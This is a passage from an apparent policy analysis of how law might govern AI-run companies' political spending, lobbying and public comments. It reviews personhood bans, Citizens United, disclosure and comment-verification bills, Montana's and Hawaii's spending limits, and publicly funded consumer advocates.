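Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it isn't conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water or astronomical objects. Tennessee's law, which completed its passage in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the state code's definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy. The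 Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains that the law's sponsors were partly reacting to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

These laws probably wouldn't stop Bayern's company, because the legal person in his scheme is the LLC, and the software only decides what the LLC does. An Ohio bill comes closer to stopping it, because it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026. Even if it passed, a human director could still sign whatever the AI proposed.

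*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls laws of this kind premature. It notes that some scholars want to give AI agents corporate-style personhood so that they have incentives to behave safely, while others might fear that this would let AI systems legally accumulate wealth and power. The second concern already applies to Bayern's LLC, whether or not a state recognizes the software as a person.

### Why may companies spend on elections?

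The Supreme Court first protected companies' political spending in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had barred companies from spending money on referendums that didn't materially affect their business, and the bank wanted to campaign against a new income tax. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the worth of an argument in informing voters "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

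*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended this to elections for office, again by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued mainly that a company is an association of citizens, who don't lose their right to speak by joining together, and that voters are entitled to hear from all sources and judge for themselves. The Court left in place the ban on direct corporate donations to federal candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make political spenders disclose who they are.

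The argument about associations fits an automated company poorly if it has no shareholders, and only loosely if its shareholders don't know what its AI is paying for. Kennedy expected shareholders who disliked a company's politics to correct them by voting. Many people who owned shares through a pension fund already couldn't do this in 2010.

The argument about listeners is much easier to apply to AI. A voter can learn from a good argument even if no human wrote it. The law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton suggested in 2016 that free speech law could come to protect AI's own output for this reason.

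But courts have sometimes let the government restrict speakers whom voters might have wanted to hear. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. Federal law bans election spending by foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents, and in 2011 a federal court upheld the ban. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the country may exclude people outside its political community from democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed without giving reasons. Congress could argue that a company with no human members is outside the political community too.

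Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 case about social media, asking whether a platform that left decisions about posts to AI would still be expressing a human choice. She didn't settle the question.

Courts would almost certainly protect political spending that a company's owners direct, because the AI is carrying out a human decision. They would probably also protect spending the owners don't check, since the company still belongs to people and judges wouldn't want to investigate who thought of each advertisement. A company without members has the weakest claim to protection, so a ban on political spending by such companies might survive in court. But a company could avoid the ban by finding one human member.

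The constitutional right to petition the government also protects lobbying. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together against truckers, even though they had made some of their material look as if it came from independent groups. So thousands of automated companies could lobby together without breaking antitrust law, even for a rule that slowed them all down, as the boards in Critch's argument might.

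### Registration and donor rules

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A company has to register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than a modest amount on lobbying. An AI system is neither an individual in the usual legal sense nor an employee, so it seems that a company whose AI wrote to every congressional office each week would have no lobbyist and would not have to register.

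If the company hired a lobbying firm, the firm would have to register and name its client. The public record would then show only the work people did, not the work AI did. Researchers who measure lobbying from these reports, as Brulle did for climate policy, might see a decline even while officials received more lobbying than ever.

The act also has older gaps. It doesn't cover public comments on proposed rules or campaigns that urge voters to contact officials, so Uber's appeal to its riders would have been exempt even if it had targeted Congress.

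Donor rules depend on people in other ways. An automated company with few managers to fund a PAC could give its own money to a super PAC. The super PAC would have to report the donation, though perhaps under the name of a shell company. Federal rules also bar foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending. An AI model isn't a national of any country, so an American company could apparently leave those decisions to a model built abroad.

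The European Union's Transparency Register would cover automated companies better. Since 2021 it has applied to any natural or legal person that tries to influence EU policy or legislation, and it counts public campaigns and draft amendments as well as meetings. A company is therefore covered whether a human or an AI does its lobbying. The company must also name someone legally responsible for it and someone in charge of its relations with the EU.

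The register is weak in other respects. Lobbyists need to register for meetings with senior officials, but often not for contact with the junior officials who draft the rules. The main penalty is removal from the register. Companies report their lobbying costs and staff time, but for an automated company both figures would be small even if its AI wrote thousands of briefs. A count of contacts with officials would be more informative.

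### Checking that a human sent the comment

An obvious remedy for cases like the fake comments to the FCC and the disputed emails in Southern California is to check who sends comments. The Comment Integrity and Management Act, which the Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins introduced in July 2026, would make federal agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026).

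The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would have let agencies publish a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies, but the committee's version dropped this option. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) reports that Higgins said he had changed the language to meet Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". The committee approved it on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, with only Republicans in favour and only Democrats against, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no further action in August. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

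The bill would make agencies check who submitted a comment, not who wrote it. A person who pasted in a page of AI-written text would pass the check, while an automated company that filed the same page under its own name might fail unless it paid a lawyer to submit it. The bill also doesn't require agencies to reject comments that fail the check.

The check also wouldn't cost a determined campaign much. If the broadband industry's contractors had needed a person to spend 20 seconds submitting each of their 8.5 million comments in 2017, the work would have taken about 47,000 hours. At $15 an hour, that would have added about $700,000 to a campaign that cost $4.2 million. The contractors could still have used stolen names, because the bill doesn't require agencies to verify commenters' identities.

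The bill's definition of a mass comment covers only "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different signatories. It leaves out the kind of submissions that would burden an agency most, such as 2,000 separate technical objections from one company. The bill also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not help a local air quality board.

A stricter check would send a confirmation link to each person named and count only those who replied. This would catch many stolen names, although fraudsters could supply email addresses they control. The main objection is that the extra step would discourage people with good reasons for caution, such as an immigrant or an employee who wants to report a danger at work, while hardly affecting a company's lawyers.

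Agencies could avoid most of this harm by asking for proof of identity only when they treat the number of comments as evidence of public opinion. An engineer's argument about a faulty safety device is just as useful if she is anonymous. But even a perfect identity check would miss a company that worked through hired lobbyists, charities it funded or customers it had alarmed, because they are all real and would pass the check.

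### Disclosing the use of AI

Several laws require people to disclose AI or automated accounts in some political settings. Since 2019, California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to mislead people online in order to influence their vote. The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A lobbying rule could similarly require a label on any letter, brief or comment that AI wrote.

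Labeling messages as AI-written might not change much. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested AI-written policy messages with and without such a label. Most participants believed the label, but it didn't make the messages significantly less persuasive. Officials might react differently, since they could use the label to decide what to read first.

A labelling rule would also apply to nearly everyone once most people used AI to write. A tenants' group that needed AI to answer a landlord's lawyers would carry the same label as the landlord, and an official who distrusted labelled letters would probably ignore more tenants than lawyers. Dishonest campaigns would leave the label off, and detection software makes too many mistakes to prove they had used AI.

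Officials would learn more if senders disclosed who paid for their messages. American appeal courts already require most outside groups that file a brief to state whether a party to the case helped write or pay for it. If agencies had a similar rule, a charity commenting on a regulation would have to report recent grants from companies that the regulation affected. This would reveal some of the links that Bertrand and colleagues found between donors and charities, though officials would have to decide how much they mattered. Messages that a company prompts through its app, as Uber has done, could be labelled as such.

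Donors' privacy is the main objection. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because some donors feared harassment. A rule limited to large grants from affected companies would expose far fewer people and might have a better chance in court. It would also exempt small groups that rely on small donations.

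### A named human for each political act

Another proposal would make a human answerable for everything an automated company does in politics. The company would name someone with the power to stop a letter, donation or campaign, and that person would face penalties for any that were fraudulent. Federal law already has a somewhat similar rule for political committees. Each must have a treasurer, who can be personally liable for some violations.

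Company accounts offer some evidence about how well such rules work. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. In the first major trial under that law, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the health care company HealthSouth, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Proving what an executive knew is hard, and would be harder if an AI had done the work and the executive had only signed it.

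An automated company could therefore hire a figurehead who signed everything. The law could make this harder by requiring signatories to read what they sign. If each of 2,000 technical objections took 15 minutes to read, one person would need 500 hours, which is more than the working hours in a typical 60-day comment period. The company could hire more signatories, so the rule would make mass filing more expensive without preventing it. But each new signatory could refuse to sign or tell a journalist what the company was doing, so the rule would bring back some of the human witnesses that automation removes.

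This would help most with unchecked lobbying, which nobody reviews. It would do little about owner-directed lobbying, because an owner who wanted a harmful rule would sign for it. A company without members would have to find a human to sign or stay out of politics.

To cover hired lobbyists, the rule would need to require a named person at the client as well as at the lobbying firm. Otherwise the company could hide behind several layers of contractors, as the coal companies did in 2009. Charities and customers would still sign for themselves, and their signatures would not show who had encouraged them.

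Individuals should be exempt. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects anonymous political speech and overturned a fine against Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A rule that applied only to companies above a certain size would avoid punishing people like her.

### Withholding the power to spend

Montana voters approved a more drastic limit on 3 November 2026. Initiative 194 passed by 65 per cent to 34 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). States create companies and give them their powers, so the initiative's supporters argue that a state can decline to give companies the power to spend on politics.

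The law covers spending on candidates, parties, political committees and ballot questions. According to the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, it applies to nonprofits, partnerships and trade associations as well as ordinary companies, and to businesses from other states that operate in Montana or spend on politics there. Individuals and political committees can still spend, and genuine news and commentary are generally exempt.

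In 2012 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending (KPAX, *Supporters submit proposed ballot measure to cut off corporate political spending*). The state's supreme court later rejected the first version of the Montana Plan, a proposed constitutional amendment, because it made more than one change at a time (KPAX, *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*). In the spring, the same court dismissed business groups' attempt to stop the revised version before the vote (Drew, 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to ‘The Montana Plan’ initiative*).

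Several nonprofits and the Montana Republican Party sued in federal court on election day to overturn the Montana initiative. The party isn't a corporation but says it benefits from corporations' spending (Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, then announced his office would not defend the law (Ambarian (2026), in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead (O’Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

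In May, Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law, which is due to take effect in July 2027. A local think tank and the US Chamber of Commerce are both suing, and by mid-November the judge had not ruled on either request to block it (Wing 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*).

#### Will the courts allow it?

Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped inspire the Montana initiative, told Montana Free Press that no case had required a state to give companies the power to spend on politics. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* thought that even the current Supreme Court would hesitate to turn company law into a constitutional matter. *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, a brief from the watchdog group CREW, argues that the safeguards the Court relied on in 2010 have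 failed.

Opponents think the states are just restricting corporate speech under a different label. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes Hawaii as reclassifying corporate speech as a "power" that the state can take away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) makes a similar complaint, calling the law a sweeping ban on political speech.

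The opponents are more likely to win under existing law. Justice William Rehnquist argued in *Bellotti* that a state need not give a business corporation the power to spend on politics, but no other justice joined him. Courts also usually stop governments from making a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right. A law that withheld the power only from companies with no human members or directors might do better, because it would be hard to name a citizen it had silenced.

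#### What would it stop?

Even if both laws survive, they won't restrict most of the lobbying in this scenario. Montana's law doesn't mention lobbying, so an automated company could still hire lobbyists, send briefs and urge its customers to write to a regulator. The law would stop the company from paying for a charity's election advertisements, but not from paying for the charity's comments on a proposed rule.

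The company's owners could also take their profits as dividends and spend the money themselves. The initiative's sponsor answers in Missoula Current that billionaires already spend in Montana's elections, but anonymously, and that the law would make their spending public. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't reduce their influence unless voters punished them for the spending.

The penalty suits ordinary companies better than automated ones. A company that breaks the law loses its limited liability, which protects owners from the company's debts, until it gives up the money it spent and meets Montana's other conditions. This should deter owners, but a company without members has no owners. The company also loses only the privileges that Montana granted, so a Delaware company would keep the limited liability that Delaware gave it.

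The proposed limits would also burden ordinary people who pool their money. A small environmental charity could no longer pay for leaflets about a local ballot question. Its members could set up a political committee to pay for them, but that would mean more paperwork, while a rich individual could buy the leaflets directly.

### Paying someone to argue for the public

A government can pay for someone to argue against companies instead of restricting them. Most American states have a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for households when electricity and gas companies ask to raise their prices. California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups whose arguments contributed substantially to a decision. A similar office could examine rules that affect automated companies, using technical staff and AI systems that citizens' groups couldn't afford.

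Tullock's model gives a rough estimate of what a publicly funded advocate could achieve. When companies fight for $100 million and citizens fight for $10 million, the companies spend about $8 million and win 91 per cent of the time. Suppose the government gives an advocate $8 million to spend for the citizens. The companies' best reply is to raise their spending to about $20 million, and the citizens' best reply is to stop spending their own money. The companies' chance of winning still falls to about 72 per cent. If the rule would cost the public $1 billion, that 19-point fall is worth about $190 million, many times the advocate's budget.

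Evidence from utilities supports this to some extent. In a 2009 study of Florida, the economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by the state's advocate accounted for most of the savings customers won in utility price reviews over about 25 years. Regulators might have ordered some of those savings anyway. An advocate's job is also simpler when nearly every household wants a lower bill. People disagree much more about automated companies, and a single office would have to choose between representing customers who like cheap goods and workers who lost their jobs.

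Whoever chooses the advocate has a lot of power. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission paid outside groups to take part in its rulemaking, and critics complained that the money went to groups that already agreed with its staff. Congress later cut the programme back.

An advocate can answer a bad argument whether it comes from a lobbyist, a charity or a customer, which none of the other proposals can do. Having an advocate also places no new duty on people who want to comment. But an advocate can't answer arguments it doesn't know about, so officials would have to publish records of their private meetings and the documents they received there.

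The companies would have good reason to lobby against the advocate's budget. A levy on the companies, fixed by law, would be harder to cut than a yearly grant. But it would also give the advocate a reason to want the companies to stay in business, as the tobacco settlement did for the states. General taxation would therefore be safer if the legislature could commit to funding several years at a time.
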